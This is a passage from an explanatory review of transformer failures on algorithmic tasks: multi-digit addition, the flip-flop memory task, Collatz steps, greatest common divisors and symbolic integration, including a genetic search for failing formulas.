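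I(a₁; e₀) > 0, I(aᵢ; eᵢ) = 0, and I(aᵢ; eᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) > 0.

The last expression means that a correlation appears once the carry out of the column is known. For example, if a column contains a 9 and produces no carry, its answer digit must be 9. To learn the higher digits, a model must learn about the carries that enter them, and this could make the lower digits easier to learn.

During training, the loss fell sharply at about the times the network's predictions came to match these correlations. This is suggestive, but another experiment provides stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues left the correct thousands digit in the training data but stopped penalizing errors on it. After 800,000 training steps, the network still got the hundreds, tens and units digits wrong about 90 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Because the operands, correct answers and architecture had not changed,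 undersampling can't explain why training failed to find the steps for the lower digits.

Changing how the network encodes positions had a similar effect. With either of two common relative encodings, networks learned the higher digits but had not learned the units digit after more than 2 million steps. A network trained to write out each column's sum before giving the answer converged in about 1,000 steps instead of about 60,000.

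The correlation-first account therefore explains the learning order in addition fairly well, but it explains the remaining errors less convincingly. A network can learn the thousands digit first and still end up with a correct method for every digit. In the blog post *shattered compositionality*, Zhong (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports that addition errors fall to about zero with enough training. He also concludes that transformers are not rule learners unless they receive carefully designed reasoning data. The experiments don't establish that, because the order in which a network learns digits doesn't show what it computes after training.

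The evidence for competing skills is less direct in sorting, where some errors persist. Early in training, the network often started its answer to 2774, 524, 996, 875 with a 2, as if the first digit mattered more than the length. This error peaked at 78 percent and later declined. Networks also took 310 steps to reach 80 percent accuracy on first digits when lengths varied, compared with 130 when every number had four digits. Zhao and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between comparing lengths and comparing digits. But varying the lengths also shifts the digits to different positions in the sequence, which could slow learning even without competition.

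### What the outputs leave open

Zhao and colleagues describe their analysis as black-box, meaning that they study the network's outputs but don't identify the internal computations that produce them. The same wrong answers could arise in two ways. The sorting network may track which number it is copying but sometimes lose that signal, which would make the swaps sporadic errors. Or it may never compute such a signal and instead infer its place from the digits it has just written, in which case it is missing a step.

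A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the network failed to compare the numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes to find information inside language models about which of two numbers is larger. Probes trained directly on the comparison generally beat a method that estimated each number separately and compared the estimates, and did much better in four of seven open models. These probes, too, were less accurate when the numbers were close, and the models may not use the information the probes found.

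*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) traces how a one-layer network sorts a list. The network's attention finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written. As its two attention heads came to handle separate ranges of numbers, the loss fell on lists like those in training but not on lists whose numbers were closer together. The network treats each number as a single token, so it can't combine digits from two numbers in its answer.

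Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, changed the signals inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They found an attention head that copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where later neurons compare the two. When they patched signals from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model gave 3 as the larger number. The patched signal therefore indicated which position held the larger number, not the number itself.

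This is direct evidence of a comparison step, but the test pairs were two-digit numbers with different leading digits, so it doesn't show how the model handles pairs whose leading digits match. For the sorting network, one could run the lists containing 6682 and 6672, patch the third digit's signal from one run into the other, and see whether the swaps appear or disappear.

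## Remembering one bit: the flip-flop task

Carrying in addition is partly a memory task, because the network has to remember a carry across any sum-to-nine columns. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, removed the digits and tested only the memory. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied inoculation.)

Their task takes its name from the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. A sequence consists of three kinds of instruction, each followed by a bit. A write stores its bit, an ignore changes nothing, and a read must return the last bit written. For example:

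write 1, ignore 0, read **1**, write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read **0**

The network has to supply the bits in bold. The second read returns 0 even though the two bits just before it are 1s. A read repeats the stored bit, so if there has been no write since an earlier read, the network can also copy its answer from that read.

### Sparse and dense sequences

Each sequence has 256 instructions, or 512 tokens. It starts with a write and ends with a read, and the instructions in between are sampled with fixed probabilities. The more ignores there are, the further back the last write tends to be. Liu and colleagues trained models on one set of probabilities and tested them on two others.

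| Sequences | Ignores | Writes | Reads | Writes per sequence | Typical distance to the last write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 26 | 10 instructions |
| Sparse test | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.5 | up to 100 instructions |
| Dense test | 10% | 45% | 45% | 115 | 2 instructions |

Every test sequence could in principle occur in training, but many are extremely unlikely to. The standard network was trained on 160,000 sequences containing about 4.2 million reads in total. The longest run of ignores just before any of those reads was probably around 70. In the sparse test, about a fifth of reads follow a run at least that long. Dense sequences are unusual for their number of writes, since no training sequence would contain close to 115.

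Nearly all the transformers made no errors on new sequences from the training mix. They were mostly right on the sparse and dense tests, but made scattered errors that Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The errors were not concentrated at any one distance from the last write.

They compared the transformers with an LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. It had 133,000 parameters, against 19 million in the standard transformer, and trained for a twentieth as many steps. It made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs.

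The transformers' error rates varied widely between seeds, and Liu and colleagues trained the standard network 500 times to measure this. Both the initial weights and the order of the data affected the error rates. Within a single run, errors on sparse sequences rose and fell while accuracy on the training mix stayed flat. Across 64 network sizes, bigger networks were not consistently better.

*TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on four-layer transformers with different position encodings. The table gives the percentage of sequences each model got entirely right, averaged over four seeds. Rotary encoding, which most current language models use, rotates the network's internal signals by an angle that depends on position.

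| Position encoding | Training mix | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned, absolute | 100 | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| Learned, relative | 100 | 41.2 | 70.5 |
| Rotary | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |

The dense scores make performance look worse than it is, because a dense sequence contains about 115 reads and a single error makes the whole sequence count as wrong. If the score covers every read and errors are independent, a score of 0.15 percent corresponds to errors on about 5.5 percent of reads. Under the same assumptions, rotary encoding's score of 72.8 percent on sparse sequences, which have three or four reads each, corresponds to errors on about 8.6 percent of reads.

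The network without position encoding handled long gaps but not many competing writes, and the rotary network did the reverse, so sparse and dense errors probably have different causes.

### Diluted attention and misleading positions

A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can do the task perfectly at any fixed length. Liu and colleagues prove this with a construction that works roughly as follows:

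1. The first layer marks every bit that follows a write instruction.
2. The second layer gives each earlier token a score of c × (m + j/T), where m is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for others, j is the token's position and T is the sequence length.
3. The highest score goes to the latest marked bit, and attention copies it.

Attention uses a function called softmax, which weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its score, so every token gets some weight, not just the one with the highest score. Neighbouring positions differ in score by only c/T, so c has to be large for one token to dominate. With 512 tokens, c has to be in the hundreds.

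If all scores lie between −s and s, no token can receive more than this share of the attention:

e²ˢ / (e²ˢ + T − 1).

With s = 4, the limit falls from 85 percent for 512 tokens to 37 percent for 5,120, an effect called dilution. Dilution alone can't explain the errors here, because the test sequences are as long as the training ones. Liu and colleagues also point out that attention spread over ignore instructions is harmless if the network discards their contents. But dense sequences contain more write instructions, which do compete for attention.

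Suppose a network attends only to writes, and gives the latest one 30 times the weight of each earlier one. In a training sequence, the other 25 or so writes can't outweigh it. At the end of a dense sequence there are about 114 earlier writes, which outweigh the latest if at least 73 of them hold the opposite bit. With random bits, that happens about 0.2 percent of the time. Such a network would appear perfect on the training mix but make rare, apparently random errors on dense sequences. One could test for this by checking whether errors are more common when most earlier writes differ from the last one.

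The other proposed cause is how attention depends on position. To find the last write, a network has to attend more to writes than to other tokens and, among writes, more to later ones. If the bias toward later tokens is too strong, a recent ignore gets more attention than a distant write, and if it's too weak, an old write gets more attention than a new one.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer, one-head network that encodes positions as plain numbers. The score that position i gives to position j includes a term a × i × j, where a depends on the learned weights. If a is positive, the last token outscores the write in a long enough sequence with one write at the start. If a is negative, a write at the start outscores one near the end. Only a = 0 works at every length, and training on short sequences doesn't force a to be exactly 0.

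A trained network of this kind behaved much as expected from the proof. On a sequence longer than those in training, it attended to the correct write at first, then gradually shifted its attention to recent tokens with no useful information.

### Rare sequences and sharper attention

Training on rare sequences reduced errors far more than any other change to the transformer. Liu and colleagues trained the standard network on an equal mixture of sequences with moderate, very high and very low shares of ignores, and 6 of 25 runs made no detectable errors. Each test contained about 350,000 reads, so a run with a perfect score could still have an error rate of up to about 9 per million. Training for longer on this mixture also reduced the number of unlucky runs.

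These tests were generated the same way as the added data, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of rare sequence. For instance, a hundred writes in a row followed by 150 ignores would be extremely unlikely in any part of the mixture.

More data from the original mix helped much less, improving results on sparse sequences but making them worse on dense ones. This isn't surprising, because ten times as much data would extend the longest run of ignores before a read only from about 70 to 80.

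The researchers also tried to make attention more selective. Attention sharpening adds a penalty during training when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. One version penalizes entropy,

H = −Σ αⱼ ln αⱼ,

where αⱼ is the share of attention on token j. Entropy is 0 when all the attention is on one token and about 6.2 when it's spread evenly over 512.

Sharpening reduced errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them. In smaller networks trained on a simplified version of the task, it sometimes put all the attention on the last write, which is the ideal pattern, and sometimes put it all on the wrong write, often an early one. So dilution can't be the whole explanation for the errors.

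Of the other changes, strong dropout on the input signals (randomly blanking out parts of them during training) helped most on sparse sequences, where it cut errors by about a factor of 100. Fixed position encodings helped on dense sequences but did not clearly help on sparse ones. Even the best runs, which combined several of these methods, made some errors. Liu and colleagues found it very hard to reliably improve results on both kinds of sequence without adding rare sequences to the training data.

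The success of rare-sequence training suggests that the errors come from undersampling, but the network still seems to have learned to look up the stored bit. It usually finds the right bit even across gaps longer than any in training, which it couldn't do if it looked only at the last few dozen tokens. The lookup is probably imprecise, and training did little to make it more precise because the imprecision almost never caused an error on the training mix. The isolated errors in long reverse addition may be of the same kind.

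Undersampling is an incomplete explanation, however, because the LSTM learned the task exactly from a small fraction of the same data. The data were therefore sufficient for a network whose design already suits the task.

### Changing the attention mechanism

More recent work has largely removed the errors without adding rare sequences. Opper and colleagues' attention mechanism first drops every token whose score falls below a threshold, giving it no attention, and then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens. If the network drops all 200 ignores that follow a write, the write still counts as the nearest token, just as it would after a short gap.

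With both changes, the network got every sequence right on all three tests for all four seeds. A network with a similar preference for recent tokens, but ordinary distances and no threshold, scored 100 percent on dense sequences and 93.4 percent on sparse ones. Reducing attention to irrelevant tokens without changing how distance works was not enough. A design that did only this scored 77.8 percent on sparse sequences, not much better than the rotary encoding it was built on.

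In *Understanding Attention Glitches with Threshold Relative Attention* (2025), the same researchers say this demonstrates that the two weaknesses underlie the flip-flop failures. That slightly overstates the result. A mechanism that prevents both weaknesses also prevents the errors, which is good evidence, but it doesn't show which weakness caused a particular error in an ordinary transformer. Four seeds are also few for a task where results vary so much.

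*PaTH Attention* (2025) instead makes the effect of distance between two tokens depend on what lies between them. The table gives the percentage of errors for networks with one layer and two heads.

| Position encoding | Training mix | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6.9 | 0.01 | 40.3 |
| PaTH | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The rotary network also makes many errors on the training mix, so its failure is not a glitch in the earlier sense. On sparse sequences it does little better than guessing. The two-layer construction uses its first layer to link each write instruction to its bit and its second to find the latest write. One layer may be too few for the rotary network to do both. Rotary networks with four layers had no trouble with the training mix.

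A new mechanism may not be necessary. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that ALiBi, an older encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty for each token of distance, solved both tests almost perfectly. It also reports that rotary networks did better on sparse sequences than on dense ones, the opposite of the other two results. The training setups differ, so the ranking of position encodings on this task is unsettled.

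The idea that a step can be present but imprecise has some theoretical support. *Learning What's Missing* (2025) studies a different task, in which a transformer must identify the symbols absent from its input. It proves that a model that solves this task in a balanced way for inputs of one and two symbols also generalizes to longer inputs, but with less precision.

### Undoing a write

A variant of the task produced a failure that looks more like a missing step. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026; not a Zhou cited earlier) tested Mamba-2, a recent recurrent architecture, with an added undo instruction that cancels the last write and restores the bit before it. After write 1, write 0, write 0, undo, the stored bit should be 0, but a network that just flips the current bit would answer 1.

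On the ordinary task, one-layer and two-layer Mamba-2 networks were perfect at the training lengths and got 96 and 99 percent of longer sequences right, respectively. With undo, the two-layer network still got 98.6 percent right at the training lengths. But undos were rare in training, and a single undo after two different bits gives the same answer whether the network restores the old bit or flips the new one.

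Zhou then tested sequences with 11 writes followed by 10 undos. Accuracy fell to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Zhou concludes that the network had learned to flip the bit. That can't be the full explanation if the written bits were random, because ten flips cancel out and leave the eleventh bit, which matches the first bit half the time. Still, the low accuracy shows that the network could not reliably restore earlier bits.

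Zhou attributes the failure to training rather than to the architecture. Such networks have been proven able to handle nested structure, but Zhou acknowledges that the proof may not extend to Mamba-2. The experiments also did not include training on long runs of undos, which would show whether more examples could teach the network to restore the right bit.

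## Collatz steps and greatest common divisors: errors that follow rules

Researchers who know that an adder uses a truncated carry rule can predict which sums it will get wrong and what wrong answers it will give. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) instead started from their networks' wrong answers and inferred what the networks were computing.

The task comes from the Collatz rule, which replaces a positive whole number n with n/2 if n is even and with (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved since Lothar Collatz proposed it in 1937, says that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number and runs two loops:

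1. While the number is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2. Call the number of repetitions k.
2. While the number is even, halve it. Call the number of repetitions k'.

Charton's slides on the work use 27 as an example. The first loop takes 27 → 41 → 62 and the second takes 62 → 31, so k = 2, k' = 1 and the answer is 31.

Each pass through the first loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, so the whole step has a simple formula:

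answer = ((3/2)ᵏ × (n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′.

For n = 27, this gives (9/4 × 28 − 1)/2 = 31. The formula is easy to apply once k and k' are known, but both depend on n.

The two loop lengths, k and k', depend only on the last few binary digits of n. The first, k, is the number of 1s at the end, so 27, which is 11011 in binary, has k = 2. As an example of finding k', if k = 1, then n = 4m + 1 for some m. The first loop gives 6m + 2, and one halving gives 3m + 1, which is odd only if m is even. So k and k' are both 1 exactly when n ends in 001. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k' + 1 binary digits always determine both lengths. A given pair (k, k') occurs in a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵏ′⁾ of odd numbers, so long loops are rare.

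### Accuracy in 56 bases

Charton and Narayanan trained one transformer for each number base from 2 to 57. They trained each on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10¹² and tested it on 100,000 more.

Exact-match accuracy ranged from 25 percent in base 3 to 99.7 percent in bases 16, 24 and 32. It was at least 88 percent in every even base except 38. In 19 of the 28 odd bases, final accuracy was close to either 56 or 71 percent.

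The scores cluster because the networks learn one class of inputs at a time, and each class has its own pair of loop lengths. A network gets less than 1 percent of a class right until it learns that class, then gets nearly all of it right. In every base, networks learn the pair (1, 1) first, then (2, 1), then (1, 2) and (3, 1), then (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1). Networks using different bases therefore fail on mostly the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 networks were both right on 80,997 of the 100,000 test numbers and both wrong on 16,955.

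Networks have an advantage in even bases because a number's final digits determine its last binary digits. In base 32 the final digit gives five of them, and in base 24 it gives three. In an odd base, every digit affects the last binary digits, which makes the problem similar to parity, a task that Altabaa and colleagues' networks failed even on their training sample. Nobody knows how the odd-base networks compute as many binary digits as they do. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks only to convert numbers from an odd base into base 2, 8, 24 or 32, none reached even 0.2 percent accuracy.

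### The right calculation with the wrong loop length

Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one. In most odd bases, the ratio was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two for about 60 to 80 percent of errors, which means the network had halved too few times.

Take 23, whose long step is

23 → 35 → 53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5.

Here k = 3 and k' = 4. The base-19 network has learned k = 3 only with k' = 1. If it follows the pattern, it computes 80 correctly, halves it once and outputs 40, which is eight times too large.

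A different error occurs when k is larger than any value the network has learned. The network then usually uses the largest k it has learned and sets k' to 1. In base 19, where the network has learned k only up to 3, this pattern accounts for 90 percent of the errors on inputs with k above 3. For 47, the correct sequence is 47 → 71 → 107 → 161 → 242 → 121, with k = 4. Under this pattern, the base-19 network would stop at 161 and halve it, giving 80.5, about two thirds of the correct answer. Numbers inside the first loop are always odd, so halving one of them never gives a whole number and the result must be rounded. That probably explains why about half of these answers are even in odd bases, although the correct answer is always odd.

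The description is precise enough to predict how often each outcome should occur. If a network has learned values of k up to some maximum, the share of inputs that produce power-of-two errors should equal the share with k up to that maximum, minus the share it gets right. The table compares these predictions with the results.

| Base | Loop lengths learned | Correct, calculated | Correct, observed | Power-of-two errors, calculated | Power-of-two errors, observed |
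|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 1) | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| 11 | also (2, 1) | 37.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 19 | also (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.3% | 55.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 27 | also (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 21.6% |

Most even bases show a less exact version of the same pattern. Every correct answer is odd, and in an even base a number is odd exactly when its last digit is, so the networks almost always write an odd last digit. An exact double of the right answer would be even, so they write a number close to it instead. In base 26, the difference is 1, 13 or 169 in 80 percent of these cases. Sometimes the network also leaves off the last digit, which divides its answer by roughly 26. Together these near-multiples make up 81 percent of the base-26 errors.

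Charton and Narayanan conclude that wrong loop lengths explain about 90 percent of all errors. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the explained share at 97 percent.)

### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

They also conclude that the limit is the loops, not the arithmetic. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) provides separate evidence that single steps are learnable. She trained transformers on one step at a time, either n/2 or 3n + 1. With enough different training numbers, the networks became almost perfect on new numbers in all six bases she tried.

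Networks needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90 percent accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. Carries explain most of this difference. In multiplication by 3 in base 10, the digits 3 and 6 behave like addition columns that sum to nine, because the carry they pass on depends on the carry they receive. For example, 3 × 333 + 1 = 1000, where the added 1 changes every digit. No digit behaves this way in a base divisible by 3. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that such bases would need less data, and when she replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, the easy bases became those divisible by 5. In bases 8 and 16, networks trained on too little data failed more often on numbers with longer runs of carry-sensitive digits. These errors came from undersampling, since more data removed them. All six bases were even, though, so the result doesn't cover the bases where networks do worst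 on the long step.

The claim about loops fits the best networks less well. The base-24 network made only 243 errors, and 93 percent of these wrong answers were within 3 percent of the correct one. A wrong loop length would have caused a much larger error. Typically the first and last digits were correct and a few in the middle were wrong, so this network seems to have got the loop lengths right and made mistakes in the arithmetic.

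Those errors occurred where k was 9 or more, and the network got nothing right when k was 11 or more. Only one odd number in 1,024 has such a long first loop. That still gives about 290,000 training examples, but the calculation involves larger powers of 3, so the network may need more.

Charton and Narayanan tested this by making all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common in training, without changing the test. In base 24, accuracy rose from 99.7 percent to 100 percent (presumably rounded), which suggests that the remaining errors came from undersampling. In every odd base, accuracy fell to about 1 percent or less, including a drop from 71.8 to 1.1 percent in base 27. A milder rebalancing, with k = 1 still the most common value, had the same effect on odd bases.

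A shortage of examples was already an unlikely explanation there, because the base-3 network was trained on about 37 million numbers with k = 2 and k' = 1 and still got hardly any of that class right. But the collapse doesn't rule out that extra examples of long loops could help, because balancing also cut the share of inputs with k = 1, which every network learns first, from 50 percent to about 6 percent. A fairer test would add long loops only after a network has mastered the short ones.

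Another experiment suggests that the obstacle is training. Charton and Narayanan trained networks to output only the two loop lengths, without doing any arithmetic, and in odd bases the networks always answered 1 and 1. Networks of the same design had learned to distinguish seven or more pairs of lengths from the same kind of input when they had to calculate the full answer. The simpler task was harder to learn, perhaps because answering 1 and 1 gets at least one of the two lengths right 75 percent of the time, so training has little to improve on at first.

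Results vary from run to run, so small differences between bases mean little. Base 45, for example, reached 82.6 percent in one set of runs and 71.8 percent in another.

### Three rules for greatest common divisors

Two years earlier, in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) had found another task where errors follow rules. He trained transformers to find the largest number that divides both of two random integers from 1 to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the network got 84.7 percent of random pairs right.

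He also built a test with about 1,000 pairs for each answer from 1 to 100, and the same network got only 13 of the 100 answers right. It had scored high on random pairs because most of them have small greatest common divisors. The chance that two random integers have greatest common divisor k is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61 percent for k = 1 but less than 0.02 percent for k = 59.

Three rules describe almost all the predictions:

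1. The network gives the same answer to every pair with the same greatest common divisor.
2. The answers it gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other pair, it gives the largest of those answers that divides both numbers.

In base 10, the greatest common divisors up to 100 that the model gets right are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, which is not on the list, so the rules predict that the model will answer 4. For 21 and 14, they predict 1 instead of 7.

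These rules also explain the accuracy on random pairs. The frequencies of the answers the network gets right add up to about 84.3 percent, close to the observed 84.7 percent. (Charton's formula gives 88.6 percent for base 10 because it combines the primes 2 and 5 incorrectly.) The result is easy to reproduce. Charton's public code, *Int2Int*, uses it as a first exercise, and the example run in *Int2Int* (2025) reaches 84.6 percent.

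The base matters because it determines which divisors can be recognized from a number's last digits. In base 10, multiples of 5 end in 0 or 5, and the last two digits show whether a number is divisible by 4, but the final digits don't show whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. A network in base 31, which is prime, learned only the answers 1 and 31. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the network got 38 answers right. Model size made almost no difference. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3 percent with under 300,000 parameters and 93.4 percent with 714 million.

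The second rule holds less strictly in large bases after long training. One base-1000 network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each, then learned to recognize multiples of 3 within five more epochs on the same training distribution.

### Changing the operands and the answers

Charton then changed the training data in two ways. With log-uniform operands, one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. With log-uniform answers, the answer k appears with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k², so large divisors are less rare. The table shows how many of the answers from 1 to 100 the networks got right in the best of a few runs.

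| Operands in training | Answers in training | Base 10 | Base 1000 | Best base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Uniform | Log-uniform | 14 | 31 | 62 |
| Log-uniform | Natural | 48 | 71 | 73 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 65 | 91 | 91 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 17 | 95 | 99 |

Models using base 10 gained the most from training on log-uniform operands, even though this made the training data less like the test data, in which most numbers have six digits. Charton suggests that networks can memorize small cases and build on them, much as children learn multiplication tables.

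With both changes, networks in the best bases got every answer right except the nine primes from 59 to 97. But in base 2, rebalancing made the network stop recognizing pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1, and its accuracy on random pairs was 16.5 percent, compared with 94.4 percent when only the operands were log-uniform. Charton attributes this to a lack of examples, which seems doubtful because about 19 percent of the training pairs still had that answer.

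When all answers were made equally common in training, the network no longer followed the rules. In base 10, it at one point answered 1 for every pair whose greatest common divisor shares no factor with 10. An epoch later it answered 11 or 19 for those pairs, and after another epoch it answered 73 for all of them. Its accuracy on random pairs dropped from 81 to 6 percent in a single epoch. Accuracy alone would suggest that the network had forgotten the task, but it was still sorting pairs into the same groups. Because no answer within a group was more common than the others, training did not favor the smallest.

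In larger bases, networks trained on uniformly distributed answers did eventually learn the large primes, but they did worse on small divisors. When the base-1000 network got 95 answers right, it recognized only 43 percent of pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1, the most common case in a random test.

How often training examples are repeated also matters. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained base-1000 networks on about a billion examples from one distribution. Networks trained on a new pair every time got 27 answers right on average, while those trained on the same 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62. A network can therefore fail on a class that it would have learned from a smaller, repeated sample of the same distribution.

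### From error patterns to counterexamples

In both tasks, the network treats inputs from a class it hasn't learned as if they belonged to one it has. The odd-base Collatz networks lack the next binary digit, and the divisor networks lack a test for another prime. Divisor networks trained on different data learned many of the missing primes, so the architecture can represent those tests. No change to the training data has yet taught the odd-base Collatz networks the missing digits.

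With these patterns, one can write down new counterexamples without a search. For the base-19 Collatz network, every number of the form 32j + 23 has k = 3 and k' of at least 2, so the network should output the correct answer multiplied by a power of two. Numbers of the form 32j + 7 have k = 3 and k' = 1, and they serve as controls because the network should get them right. For the original base-10 divisor network, one can take any two numbers with no common factor and multiply both by 3. The network should then output 1 instead of 3.

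If a prediction this specific were wrong, a few dozen new inputs would be enough to show it. Each prediction also covers a whole class of inputs, whereas a blind search finds counterexamples one at a time, and someone then has to work out what they have in common.

Finding the rules behind these errors took more than a list of failures. In the Collatz case, an exact-match score would not have shown the pattern. Charton and Narayanan saw it only when they divided the wrong answers by the right ones, and they also needed the mathematics that links loop lengths to binary endings. In the divisor case, a random test set of 100,000 pairs contains only about 17 with greatest common divisor 59, so Charton needed a test set with equal numbers of pairs for each divisor.

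The method also requires a test that produces errors. The odd-base Collatz networks made thousands of errors in every test, but an adder that fails only on long carry chains may make none in 10,000 random sums.

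## Symbolic integration: a genetic search for failures

When a random test produces few errors, an automatic search can look for more if a program can check each answer quickly. Symbolic integration meets this condition. Integrating a formula means finding another formula whose derivative is the original, so x²/2 is an integral of x. Finding an integral can be very hard, but a program can check one just by differentiating it, which follows fixed rules.

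In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a six-layer transformer to integrate formulas symbolically. Charton also worked on the Collatz and divisor networks. The network takes a formula as a sequence of symbols in which each operation comes before what it acts on. For example, 17cos(83x) becomes ×, 17, cos, ×, 83, x, with each number split further into a sign and its digits. The network outputs the integral in the same notation, without intermediate steps.

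The training pairs came from three generators:

- The forward generator writes a random formula and asks a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly, to integrate it.
- The backward generator writes a random formula and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original formula the answer.
- The third generator combines known integrals through integration by parts.

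The network generates answers with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. When it generates ten candidates, a problem counts as solved if any of them differentiates back to the original formula. A network trained on all three kinds of data solved 95.6 percent of the forward test problems, 99.5 percent of the backward ones and 99.6 percent of those from integration by parts.

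These scores depend heavily on the training data. A network trained only on backward data solved 27.5 percent of forward problems, even with 50 candidates, and failed on simple formulas such as x⁵sin(x). The backward generator rarely produces such a formula because its integral is long. Adding integration-by-parts data raised the score to 56.1 percent, and adding forward data as well raised it to 94.3 percent, so most of the original failure was due to undersampling.

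In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) searched for formulas that the network trained on all three kinds of data still got wrong, using its published weights.

### How SAGGA searches

Their search program, SAGGA (Symbolic Archive Generation with Genetic Algorithms), treats a formula as a tree. Operations and functions sit at the branching points, and numbers and x sit at the leaves. The search then runs in rounds:

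1. It starts from a small set of seed formulas, by default 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1.
2. It makes 1,000 mutated copies. A mutation can replace a leaf with a random integer or a small formula, change an operation, or add a term.
3. The network integrates every copy, and SAGGA gives each one a fitness score, which is zero if the network's answer is correct.
4. Copies that score above a threshold go into an archive of failures.
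5. SAGGA sorts the candidates into ten clusters of similar formulas and takes the fittest from each cluster as seeds for the next round.

The search stops when the archive is full, usually at 1,000 failures. Clustering keeps the archive from filling with variations on the first failure found.

For instance, one mutation turns the seed x into 119ˣ. The correct integral is 119ˣ/ln(119), but the network outputs 119ˣ⁻¹. The search adds 119ˣ to the archive and mutates it to generate similar formulas to test.

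The fitness function determines what kind of failure the search looks for. Let m(f) be 1 if the network fails on formula f and 0 if it succeeds. To find short failures, which are easier to interpret, SAGGA uses

F(f) = m(f) / |f|,

where |f| is the length of the formula. To find failures near a set S of problems that the network solves, it uses

F(f) = m(f) / min d(f, s),

where the minimum is over all s in S and d measures the distance between two formulas. Welleck and colleagues computed this distance with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, which converts each formula into a list of numbers.

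In the runs that changed only the integers in simple formulas, the search collected 1,000 failures in four rounds of about four minutes each. Each round had 1,000 candidates, so at least a quarter of all candidates must have been failures, and random sampling from the same formulas would also have found many. The genetic algorithm is more useful for finding varied failures and for steering toward a chosen kind. No mutation introduces a sine or a cosine, so the search finds trigonometric failures only if a seed already contains such a function. This kind of search also cannot establish that no failures remain, which takes a formal verifier.

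### Functions the network never saw

When Welleck and colleagues let SAGGA use all its mutations, it found many formulas whose integrals need functions absent from the training data. For example, the integral of 169sin(4x)/x involves the sine integral, a special function which the network has no symbol for, so the network writes something else.

Other formulas in the archive, such as xˣ, have no closed-form integral. No answer could pass the check, so these are not counterexamples in the usual sense. SAGGA still counts them as failures because m(f) is 1 whenever the check fails.

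This also weakens the search near solved problems. One failure it found close to −x² + x + ln(4)tan(x) is the same formula with tan(17x²) in place of tan(x). The two formulas look alike as text, but the second has no integral in terms of the standard functions. Some of the other failures are genuine. For example, the network integrates √(3x + 3) − 2 but not √(14 + 62/x) − 2, which does have an integral in terms of those functions.

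### Large numbers

The random formulas used to generate the training data contained only integers from −5 to 5. Larger integers appeared when the generators differentiated and simplified these formulas. In a sample of 200,000 training formulas, 99.4 percent of the positive integers were between 1 and 100, and only 0.2 percent were between 100 and 200.

As Welleck and colleagues increased the coefficients in simple formulas beyond 100, the failure rate on some formulas rose to nearly 100 percent. The most obvious explanation is that the training data had too few examples with such coefficients. The three training sets held 80 million problems. If each contained one positive integer on average, the 0.2 percent that fell between 100 and 200 would still amount to about 160,000 integers, or roughly 1,600 for each value. But those would be spread over every kind of formula, and few would be the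 coefficient of a cosine.

The network also made more errors on larger formulas. It was trained on formulas with at most 15 operations. Its first choice was wrong on 1.6 percent of new formulas within that limit, 10.7 percent of those generated with a limit of 20 operations and 59.2 percent of those with a limit of 35.

### Failures inside the trained range

The network's failures on small formulas with coefficients below 100 are harder to explain. Welleck and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of coefficients for most of the functions in the table. The last three columns give the share of problems for which the network's top 1, 10 or 50 candidates included no correct answer.

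| Problem | Correct integral | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁x | k₁x²/2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁ln(k₂x) | k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
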